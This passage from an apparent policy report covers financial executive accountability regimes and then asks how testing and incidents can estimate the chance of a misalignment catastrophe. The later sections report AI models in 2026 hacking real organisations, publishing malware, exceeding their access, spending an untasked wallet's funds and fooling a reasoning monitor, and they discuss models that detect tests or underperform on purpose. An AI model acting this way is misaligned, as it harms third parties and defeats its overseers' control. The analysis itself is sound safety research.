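Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which began with banks in March 2024, centres on pay. Firms must generally defer at least 40% of an accountable executive's bonus for at least four years, and must cut the bonus if the executive fails in their duties. Britain covers deferred bonuses in separate pay rules. Unlike British regulators, Australian regulators do not vet executives before registering them, but they can disqualify them afterwards. Deferral means the firm still holds the money when a problem comes to light, although four years may be too short for a risk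 that takes a decade to appear.

Ireland's version is closest to Britain's. Since July 2024, banks, insurers and some investment firms have had to produce statements of responsibilities and a management responsibilities map, and senior executives have had a legal duty to take reasonable steps. Ireland's central bank can also now pursue individuals directly for breaching their own duties. Previously, it had to establish a breach by the firm before it could act against anyone who took part in it.

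Hong Kong and Singapore rely less on new law. Since 2017 Hong Kong's securities regulator has required firms to name a "manager-in-charge" for each of eight core functions, such as risk management and compliance. This requirement created no new liability, and the regulator uses its existing powers against those at fault. Singapore's central bank issued guidelines in 2020 that describe outcomes, such as clear responsibilities for senior managers. Breaking the guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect how the central bank rates and supervises the firm.

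### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

British firms broadly support the regime but complain about the paperwork. In its July 2025 consultation, HM Treasury said that it and the regulators aimed to halve the burden. It proposed taking the certification requirements out of the Act and letting firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. It also wanted to loosen the detailed legal requirements for updating statements of responsibilities, while keeping the principle that responsibilities should be clear.

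The regulators have already made the changes that needed no new law. For example, the FCA explains that when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, whereas it previously had to obtain approval within that time. The larger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

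On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed how to use the new freedom. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported that they would end formal certification and replace pre-approval with notification for some senior posts at larger firms. The FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they spend complying with the regime, which implies a current cost of roughly £430 million a year. Consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to make the changes in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the Bill.

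Much of the regime would stay. Firms would still have to check that relevant staff are competent and suitable, but they would no longer issue annual certificates. The conduct rules would remain, although firms would report disciplinary cases for most staff only if they end in dismissal or a final written warning. Senior managers whom a firm appoints by notification would have the same duty of responsibility as those whom a regulator approves.

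*FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the LMA, the insurance market's trade body, wants the changes sooner. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that firms left to vet their own managers will let unsuitable people through. The FCA accepts that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and is relying on firms' own duties and senior managers' accountability to make up for this.

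## Did the Senior Managers and Certification Regime change how bankers behave?

The planned cuts to vetting make sense only if accountability changes what managers do. There is good evidence that the SM&CR led banks to record more clearly who is responsible for what, and weaker evidence, mostly from bankers' own reports, that it changed their attitudes. No published study appears to show that it made banks take fewer harmful risks.

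### Clearer records

In 2019, three years after the regime began, officials interviewed 45 people at 15 banks and similar firms for the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*. Senior managers at every firm could explain what they were accountable for, and firms said the regime was helping them improve their controls. The officials did not check these answers against documents, though different firms gave similar accounts. Many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business, and most could not demonstrate that their assessments of certified staff worked. These admissions are more believable than the praise because the bankers were talking to a regulator with power over them.

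In early 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority ran a larger exercise, a voluntary survey completed by 120 of the 140 banks and insurers it invited. According to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the most common improvement was in handovers from one manager to the next, reported by 94% of firms, followed by compliance training (85%) and the clarity of board responsibilities (79%). Fewer firms, 71%, said that the regime had improved their culture.

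Academics independent of the regulators heard much the same. Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had helped implement the regime or were personally subject to it. All seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about culture and professionalism. Some also thought firms had gone into "over-drive" in 2016 and that regulators had since turned their attention elsewhere.

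Clear records help supervisors, who can put a question to one person instead of a committee. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. In letters to banks after important meetings, supervisors increasingly asked which senior manager would deal with a particular risk.

However, naming a manager as responsible for a risk does not guarantee that anyone deals with it. Credit Suisse's British subsidiaries had been under the regime for five years when Archegos defaulted. In 2023 the PRA fined them £87 million for failures in risk management and governance related to Archegos.

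### What bankers say about their attitudes

The most favourable evidence is a 2019 survey by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. UK Finance reported "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk", according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. But a trade association benefits if the public believes its members have reformed, and senior managers are unlikely to say that they are still careless. UK Finance also conceded that there was less evidence of change among other staff.

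The most quoted figure comes from the PRA's evaluation, in which about 95% of respondents said the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour. However, the PRA had sent one part of its survey to the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm and the other part to the department that ran it. These people were judging their own work. They were also sending their answers to the PRA, which supervises their firms, and the PRA itself advised caution for that reason.

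The senior managers were also less likely to see an improvement in the working practices they knew best, their own and those of their immediate colleagues (83%), than across the industry (94%).

The best sign that attitudes changed is probably a survey of bank staff, though it is a modest one. Employees have less reason than senior managers to exaggerate how responsibly those managers behave. Each year the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, asked staff at its member firms whether senior leaders took responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The survey covered a growing range of employees, so some of the increase may come from changes in who answered. Other reforms may also have contributed. Most of the firms in the FCA's stocktake had started to work on their culture before 2016, prompted by past scandals, new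 pay rules and the law that made large banks separate their high-street business from their investment banking.

Two consultations in 2023 produced similar praise. HM Treasury received 83 responses, mainly from financial firms, trade bodies and the lawyers and compliance specialists who advise them. Over two thirds said that the regime had achieved its aims. The FCA and PRA received 140 responses to a parallel paper. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) reports that 89% agreed that the regime had made it easier to hold individuals to account, 71% that it had improved conduct and the safety of firms, and only 57% that it had made it easier for firms to discipline their own staff. These figures rest partly on the FCA's judgement of the tone of responses that did not use its questionnaire.

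The regime costs firms hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which gave them some reason to criticise it in these consultations, so their support is not simply self-serving. But a firm that wants cheaper rules has little to gain from telling its regulator that the rules have failed, because the regulator might replace them with stricter ones. It is better off praising the aims and complaining about the paperwork, as many respondents did.

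The best study of attitudes comes from Australia, which introduced a similar regime for its largest banks in 2018. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations, covering both accountable executives and their subordinates. It found that the regime made executives feel more accountable and work more diligently. The benefits varied from bank to bank, according to Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*. This design is stronger than that of the British surveys because subordinates can contradict a manager who exaggerates. But the study still relies on what people said about the change, and it had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

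### Did banks take fewer harmful risks?

Half of the firms in the PRA's survey reported that the industry had become more risk-averse. This is the closest any of the British evaluations comes to measuring risk-taking, but it is ambiguous. A more risk-averse bank might refuse to finance a client like Archegos, or it might turn down a sound loan to a small manufacturer because nobody wants to sign for it.

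To find out whether the regime reduced harmful risks, a researcher would need to estimate what the same banks would have done without it. No published study appears to do this, and it would be difficult. All British banks came under the regime on the same day in March 2016, so none was left outside it for comparison. Comparing them with banks in the rest of Europe is also difficult because Britain voted to leave the European Union less than four months later, which may itself have changed how British banks behaved.

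Later extensions of the regime don't help much to isolate its effect either. Insurers joined in full in December 2018, but their senior staff were already under a similar scheme. Most other financial firms joined in December 2019, just before the pandemic disrupted almost every measure of financial risk. Throughout the period, banks were also adjusting to stricter financial rules. By 2019 they held ten times more of the highest-quality capital than before these reforms, according to UK Finance's *SMCR*. If a bank became safer after 2016, the extra capital could explain it as easily as the named managers.

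### Bankers with their own money at stake

A study of nineteenth-century America gives the clearest evidence that personal liability changes what bankers do. When a national bank failed, its shareholders could lose their shares and also owe the bank's creditors up to the shares' face value. Bank presidents held shares in their own banks, so a failure could cost them much of their wealth and, under traditional marriage law, much of their wives' property too. The New England states then passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, which reduced the liability of bankers who married afterwards.

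Suppose a banker has $20,000 and his wife brings another $30,000 to the marriage. The failure of his bank could cost them up to $50,000 if they married before the law changed, but at most $20,000 if they married afterwards. A successful risky loan would pay the same in both cases, so a couple who married after the change would have more to gain from one relative to what they could lose.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses records from 1867 to 1880 to compare banks whose managers had married before these laws with banks whose managers had married after them. The banks whose managers had less liability borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The differences were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most,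 which is harder to explain by the possibility that bankers who married later were younger or bolder.

One objection to personal liability is that it will make bankers too afraid to finance useful new ventures. Koudijs and his colleagues describe a test of this in the Cato Institute's *For Richer, for Poorer*, using about 1,000 manufacturing firms from the 1870 census. They looked at which firms had adopted steam power, then an expensive new technology. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether the local bank presidents had married before or after the laws. The more cautious bankers do not seem to have held back this kind of investment.

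However, the New England bankers faced a different kind of liability from British senior managers. They could lose money if their bank failed, even if they had managed it well, whereas British managers are protected if they took reasonable steps. The study therefore supports making bankers share in the losses more than it supports fining them for careless management.

### Bonuses

Bankers today have more to lose through their bonuses than through their employer's debts. British pay rules, like Australia's, require banks to defer part of the bonuses of senior staff and other significant risk-takers, and banks can also recover bonuses already paid. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting variable pay after nearly 400 serious incidents. The PRA could not tell whether the SM&CR had made these cuts larger or more frequent. Banks do use the power to cut pay, but it is unclear from these figures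 whether bankers take more care because of it.

Another pay rule, the European Union's bonus cap, limits bankers' bonuses to the size of their salaries, or twice that if shareholders agree. Britain inherited the cap and abolished it on 31 October 2023. Yerramilli (2025) compared British banks with banks in the European Union before and after the repeal. British banks showed no significant increase in credit risk or tail risk, but they borrowed more relative to their capital and their share prices became more sensitive to movements in the whole market.

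The mixed result suggests that pay affects some kinds of risk more than others. Yerramilli suggests that other rules introduced after the financial crisis now restrain bankers whatever their bonuses. The SM&CR could be one of those rules, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the others. The timing also complicates the comparison, because the government first announced the repeal in its "mini-budget" of September 2022, which caused turmoil in British bond markets. The cap limited the size of bonuses, so its repeal does not test the effect of delaying or recovering them.

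### The enforcement record

Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was the first person to be penalised under the SM&CR. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had hired. The FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 in May 2018 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. Hickman, in *Reforming Bank Culture*, thought the fine inadequate because it was only a fraction of Staley's yearly pay.

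In a second case, the FCA concluded that he had approved a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the FCA's decision to ban him from senior posts in finance and set the fine at about £1.1 million.

Neither of Staley's cases was about the risks his bank took, but the case of Carlos Abarca comes closer. He was chief information officer of TSB, a high-street bank, when it moved its customers' records to a new computer system in April 2018 and many customers lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its main supplier properly, and in 2023 it fined him £81,620. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

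By 8 July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules. They had led to eight final fines, six of them accompanied by bans. Another 22 investigations were continuing, and the FCA had decided on further penalties that the individuals could still challenge. Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of the small bank BancTrust, is among those who have gone to the Upper Tribunal. The FCA wants to fine him £99,600 for negligently failing to tell it about three matters, according to Saunders in *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*.

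Few investigations of senior managers end in a penalty. In a 2024 freedom of information response, the FCA said it had closed 30 such cases since the start of 2022, excluding two in which it had dropped the SM&CR allegations. Of the 30, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. The FCA opened 12 new cases against senior managers in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024. The number later rose somewhat. The law firm Ashurst reports that a later group of 45 new cases against individuals included seven senior managers, three of them chief executives.

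Fines became more frequent in 2026. The FCA's *2026 fines* (2026) includes eight people fined wholly or partly under the conduct rules between January and September, for a total of about £3.6 million, of which the hedge fund manager Crispin Odey's fine was £1,529,374. The FCA found a lack of integrity in seven of the eight cases, including his. Most of the people whose work it specifies were in asset management, broking or investment advice, and it does not describe any of them as having taken excessive risks with a bank's money.

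The cases open in 2024 show a similar emphasis. Of 23 investigations into senior managers, seven were mainly about honesty, integrity and reputation, three about managerial failings and three about systems and controls. The regulators have therefore shown that they will punish a manager who deceives them, but they have punished honest managers who let their firms take too much risk much less often.

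Firms also still pay far more in fines than individuals do. In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined seven firms a total of £122 million and 18 individuals a total of £7 million, according to its *Enforcement data*. These figures cover fines under all the FCA's rules, not only the SM&CR.

### Deterrence that works, or a threat that nobody believes?

Some of the experts whom Hickman and Brener cite argue that regulators will find few people to fine if the threat of a penalty keeps managers careful, and that the point of the regime is to deal with problems before they grow. The PRA likewise describes its side of the regime as led by supervision rather than enforcement.

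The regime may also have some of its effect before anyone takes up a post. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate. Some withdrawals may have involved candidates who expected to be rejected, in which case the regime kept out unsuitable managers without this appearing in the enforcement figures. Others may have had nothing to do with suitability.

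The opposite view is that managers have noticed how rarely the regime is enforced. Several respondents to HM Treasury said some senior managers now believed that breaking the rules would not lead to enforcement. The FCA heard the same concern, and some respondents warned it that the threat of enforcement would become a "waning deterrent". This criticism is more persuasive than the praise in the same consultations, because firms do not usually ask their regulator to punish more executives like their own.

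Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, reached a similar conclusion after analysing the law and how regulators had applied it. She thought the design promising, but saw "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" in practice. When she wrote about the regime again soon afterwards, Staley's was the only penalty. But she acknowledged that the lack of cases might show the regime was working.

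Both views predict few fines, so the number of fines doesn't show which is right. The number of abandoned cases seems more informative, because a regulator that had deterred misconduct would have little to investigate. A critic quoted in MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* used this argument to deny that the regime was an effective deterrent. But many of the abandoned cases may have been weak from the start. The FCA's chair told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that its enforcement staff used to take on "pretty much every case that comes in the door", according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024). HSF Kramer calculated that 93% of senior manager cases ended without action, while the FCA's chief executive wants no more than a third of cases to end that way.

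Firms' reports to the regulator are equally hard to interpret. A firm must notify the PRA when it disciplines someone for breaking a conduct rule. In the regime's first four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, across about 7,850 senior manager posts, and called the number modest. Senior managers may rarely have broken the rules, or their firms may have been reluctant to discipline them formally and have to report it.

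A better test would take every case in which regulators fined a bank for poor risk management and count how often they also penalised the manager responsible for that area. If the threat of penalties deters managers, there should be few such failures, and if the threat is empty, there should be many failures with no individual penalised. The fines at TSB and Credit Suisse show that serious failures still happened after 2016, but without a count from before the regime, nobody can tell whether they became rarer.

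More enforcement would not necessarily help. In *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, Keller and Kokkinis (2022) argue that a regulator can damage a firm's culture by punishing too harshly as well as too little. If managers think enforcement is rigid, they may focus on ticking boxes and assume that good conduct requires nothing more than following the rules. Hickman and Brener's interviewees thought the lack of enforcement mattered little, except for the signal it sent. But deterrence depends on that signal, because managers can respond only to the penalties they expect.

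### Side effects

The most consistent complaint is about defensive record-keeping. Hickman and Brener's earlier summary of their interviews, *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), reported that some managers felt they had to "lawyer up" or avoid risk in case they became personally liable. Some firms in the PRA's survey thought risk aversion had increased partly because they didn't know what they were supposed to document. In Australia, too, the drawback people mentioned most often was the work of documenting reasonable steps.

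The standard itself is part of the difficulty. In 2019 many senior managers told the FCA they were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and wanted more guidance. The FCA replied that no list could cover every situation and that attempting one would not help. A precise list would let managers do only what was on it. The vague standard regulators have chosen encourages managers to record everything, so some unnecessary paperwork is probably unavoidable.

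Most respondents to the FCA disagreed with a minority who said that accountability might lead some senior managers to retreat into their own areas and protect themselves instead of cooperating. Some respondents said that non-executive directors now challenged executives more robustly because they knew what they were responsible for. Researchers in Australia likewise found little sign that managers were working in isolation or were excessively fearful.

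The regime mostly did not drive good candidates away, although many people had expected it to. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said it had not made any senior post hard to fill. Those that disagreed mentioned heads of operations and chief risk officers, whose responsibilities are especially broad, and a few thought fewer people were willing to become non-executive directors. The FCA's stocktake found some reluctance among candidates from outside finance. Hickman and Brener's interviewees did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money" to take senior jobs.

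Some decisions seem to have become slower. The FCA found that firms had tightened their approval of new products, which it did not see as a bad thing if they struck the right balance. Delays in appointing managers are harder to defend. By 2023 the regulators had a large backlog of applications, and firms complained to HM Treasury that vacant senior posts made it harder to respond to new risks. The regulators have since cleared the backlog and now decide almost all applications within three months.

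Regulatory references are meant to stop bad employees from moving between firms, but some firms write vague ones because they worry that a former employee will sue them over a critical reference. Others are nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contains even a minor criticism. The PRA was concerned that references might be punishing people too severely for mistakes they could have learned from.

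## What can testing and incidents show about the chance of a misalignment catastrophe?

An executive who had to keep the chance of catastrophe below a stated limit would need an estimate of that chance. The most direct way to get one is to watch how AI systems behave. Developers run each new model through many test tasks before release, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of models that had broken into real computer systems or worked around restrictions. Such evidence can show that a model is dangerous, but it rarely shows that a model is safe enough, because an acceptable rate of catastrophe is far too low to measure by counting cases.

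### How much a clean test record proves

A model that does nothing dangerous in 3,000 test tasks could still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails in one task in 10,000 on average, it has about a three in four chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure.

Statisticians therefore ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became implausible. If the model fails each task with probability p, and one result does not affect another, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a record is implausible if it would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible failure rate then satisfies

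(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the upper limit on the failure rate. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3,000 clean tests therefore support a bound of 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million clean tests. If each realistic test takes 10 hours, running them all would occupy 10,000 copies of the model for about four months, and by then the developer might have a newer model to test.

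Even a failure rate of 1 in a million is high for a widely used system. If a model does a billion tasks for customers over its lifetime, that rate allows 1,000 failures. Most would be far less serious than a catastrophe. To keep the chance of a catastrophe over those billion tasks below 1%, the rate of catastrophe must be below 1 in 100 billion per task. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 billion tests without a catastrophe, or 300 for each customer task.

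### Why tests for misalignment prove even less

The rule of three assumes that each test is an independent sample of the situations in which the model will be used. A light bulb factory can come close to this by testing bulbs taken at random from the production line, but tests for misalignment fall well short of it.

One reason is that developers do not know which situations to test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI,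 the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one that belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution, so repeating the existing tests a million times would not have exposed the problem. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog, likewise argues that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. Testing for catastrophes is especially limited, because no developer can give a model control of a real power grid to see what it does.

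Studies in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave better when they write in their reasoning that they are being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of 3,000 clean tests would then contain any information about its behaviour in use, and the developer would not know which 30. The bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

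Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a true simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions, but only after writing that their environment was simulated. They were right, and they might have stopped in a real one. However, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated during the real attack. Researchers later reran that attack from various points, adding clues that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

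Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the fictional target. A developer who runs 100 scenarios 30 times each has 3,000 results, but if the copies tend to behave alike in each scenario, the bound is closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 3,000.

Shared weaknesses matter even more once the model is in use. An average of 1 failure per million tasks could mean 1,000 scattered failures in a billion tasks, which a company might catch one by one. The same average could also come from a 1-in-1,000 chance that some event, such as a message that spreads between AI agents, makes a million copies fail together. The expected number of failures is the same, but the second case has a much worse tail risk. Tests would almost certainly miss it because the triggering event would not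 have happened yet.

Finally, the results apply only to the model that the developer tested. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The next model could be better or worse. Giving the same model a new tool or longer tasks also takes it outside the conditions that the developer tested.

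### What rates do the 2026 incidents support?

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money in it to buy something.

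The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour, such as exploiting a basic software flaw or avoiding a fee to access data. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

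Turning OpenAI's 19 cases into a rate requires knowing how many tasks gave a model a chance to misbehave. The rate would be about 1 in 53,000 if there were a million such tasks, and about 1 in 53 million if there were a billion.

The number 19 is also uncertain, because it depends on how hard people looked. In October, OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, another episode that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed. An analyst could count these posts as one incident or as thousands.

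Anthropic published denominators for its hacking incidents. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked real organisations. In August it found a seventh among tests the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity, 9.2 million of which showed signs of internet access in an initial scan. This search found the same incidents and no others as serious.

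| What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks in the hacking tests it first reviewed | 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500 |
| Attacks in records with signs of internet access | 7 in 9.2 million, or about 1 in 1.3 million |
| Attacks in all the records it searched | 7 in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise | About 80% |

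All four figures can be correct because they measure different things. The lowest, 1 in 69 million, covers all of Anthropic's testing and training, in which few tasks involved hacking. The highest, 80%, covers one model given an impossible hacking task and an apparent way out. A company that wanted to appear within a risk limit could cite the lowest figure, and a critic could cite the highest, so a limit on such events would have to specify the denominator in advance.

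With so few events, chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the three incidents in the first review were independent, they would be compatible with any rate between about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 230,000. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from such a rate, an analyst would also need to know what share of these attacks could become one. There is no data on past catastrophes to estimate that share from, because none has yet occurred.

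### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

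In 1976, partly in response, NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from across American aviation. The regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. NASA warns that these voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. To calculate rates, the regulator divides the number of events that controllers must record, such as aircraft entering a runway without permission, by the number of takeoffs and landings.

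AI developers have recently benefited in a similar way from sharing warnings. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and found its first three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

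However, AI has no equivalent of the controllers' records. OpenAI acknowledged that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, and then wrote its own. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reported that OpenAI's framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Until companies count the same things, a developer that searches its records carefully will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't.

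Developers also investigate their own incidents, whereas an independent agency investigates American air accidents. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

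### Do small failures predict large ones?

A near miss in the air usually has the same cause as a crash, so removing the cause prevents both. Some AI incidents resemble near misses. Anthropic attributes the attacks partly to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. PyPI's security systems limited the damage by removing the malicious package after about an hour. A more capable model with the same tendency could do much more damage if its task were more important than an exercise. In separate case studies, Anthropic treats small failures, such as altered records and hidden code changes, as "anchor points" that let developers measure dangers that would otherwise be abstract.

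Other kinds of catastrophe might give little warning. A system with a harmful long-term aim would have reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempts to evade oversight, so those incidents are poor evidence about such a system. Agents have concealed their behavior in other incidents, though. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and 25 of them involved deception as well as overreach.

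The rate of common accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, the oil company BP had taken declining injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. But the precautions that prevent falls and cuts do little to prevent explosions. A decline in AI incidents would be even harder to interpret, because models might have become better behaved or better at hiding what they do.

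### Do developers claim more confidence than they have?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that developers' policies depend on knowledge nobody has. It covers five policies issued between December 2023 and March 2025 and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A developer that relies on capability thresholds carries on as long as its tests show no dangerous ability, which makes sense only if it has thought of every important danger and its tests would detect them. None of the five policies provided for estimating the chance that either assumption was wrong.

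Both assumptions are doubtful. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, since a better prompt or further training may bring out more, and a capable model might underperform on purpose. The risks a developer has identified are also only part of the total. For example, a developer might reduce each of ten known dangers to a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that it has overlooked another danger, and that danger would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overlooked danger adds 0.5%, five times as much as the known ones combined.

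Collman and his colleagues want developers to publish their estimates of total risk and of how reliable their tests and safeguards are, along with the residual risk they would accept, even if some of the numbers are guesses. They suspect companies avoid this because honest figures would alarm investors and politicians.

This is a strong case against treating a clean test record as proof of safety. It is weaker support for their further view that disaster is very likely, because tests that can't establish a low probability can't establish a high one either. That view rests on theoretical arguments about superhuman systems. Still, a company that wants to go ahead should have to show that the risk is low, and it has the best access to the evidence.

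The developers' best reply is that they do not have to rely on clean tests alone. Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. A developer can support such a conclusion by showing that a model lacks an ability the catastrophe requires. A model that loses track of its work after an hour cannot secretly run a campaign lasting months, whatever its aims. If it fails even at much easier versions of the task, the conclusion would be wrong only if the model were hiding a great deal of ability.

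Testing layers of safeguards separately can also support a low estimate, with far fewer tests. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in at most 1 task in 10,000, a monitor misses at most 1 attempt in 100, and access controls fail to stop at most 1 in 100 of the attempts the monitor misses. If the layers fail independently, sabotage succeeds in at most 1 task in 100 million. By the rule of three, testing that figure directly would take 300 million trials without a failure, but testing the three parts separately would take only about 30,600. Aircraft engineers use similar reasoning, so a new airliner can carry passengers without first completing 3 billion hours of test flights.

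The calculation fails if the same weakness defeats several layers. If it lets 1 attempt in 1,000 past both the monitor and the access controls, the risk is about eleven times higher. Anthropic found an example when it checked whether its safeguards would have caught its three main incidents, which happened in tests run without the usual protections against hacking. One set of safeguards, built into a released model, would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reviews models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

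The argument that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe weakens as models improve. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, so a developer of similar models could hardly argue that they cannot escape. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News. For the most capable models, a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore depends increasingly on the safeguards, and on how often they would fail together against a system trying to defeat them. Developers can measure part of this by attacking their own safeguards, but for the rest they need risk models or expert judgement.

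## Can risk models and expert forecasts supply a usable probability?

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study estimating how often a nuclear reactor would have a catastrophic accident, although almost none had happened. Its analysts broke the accident down into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each, and combined the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, cites this study as an inspiration for modelling AI risks.

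The method can produce a number for almost any danger, but for a misalignment catastrophe most of the inputs are guesses, and modest disagreements about them multiply into very large ones about the result.

### Building a probability step by step

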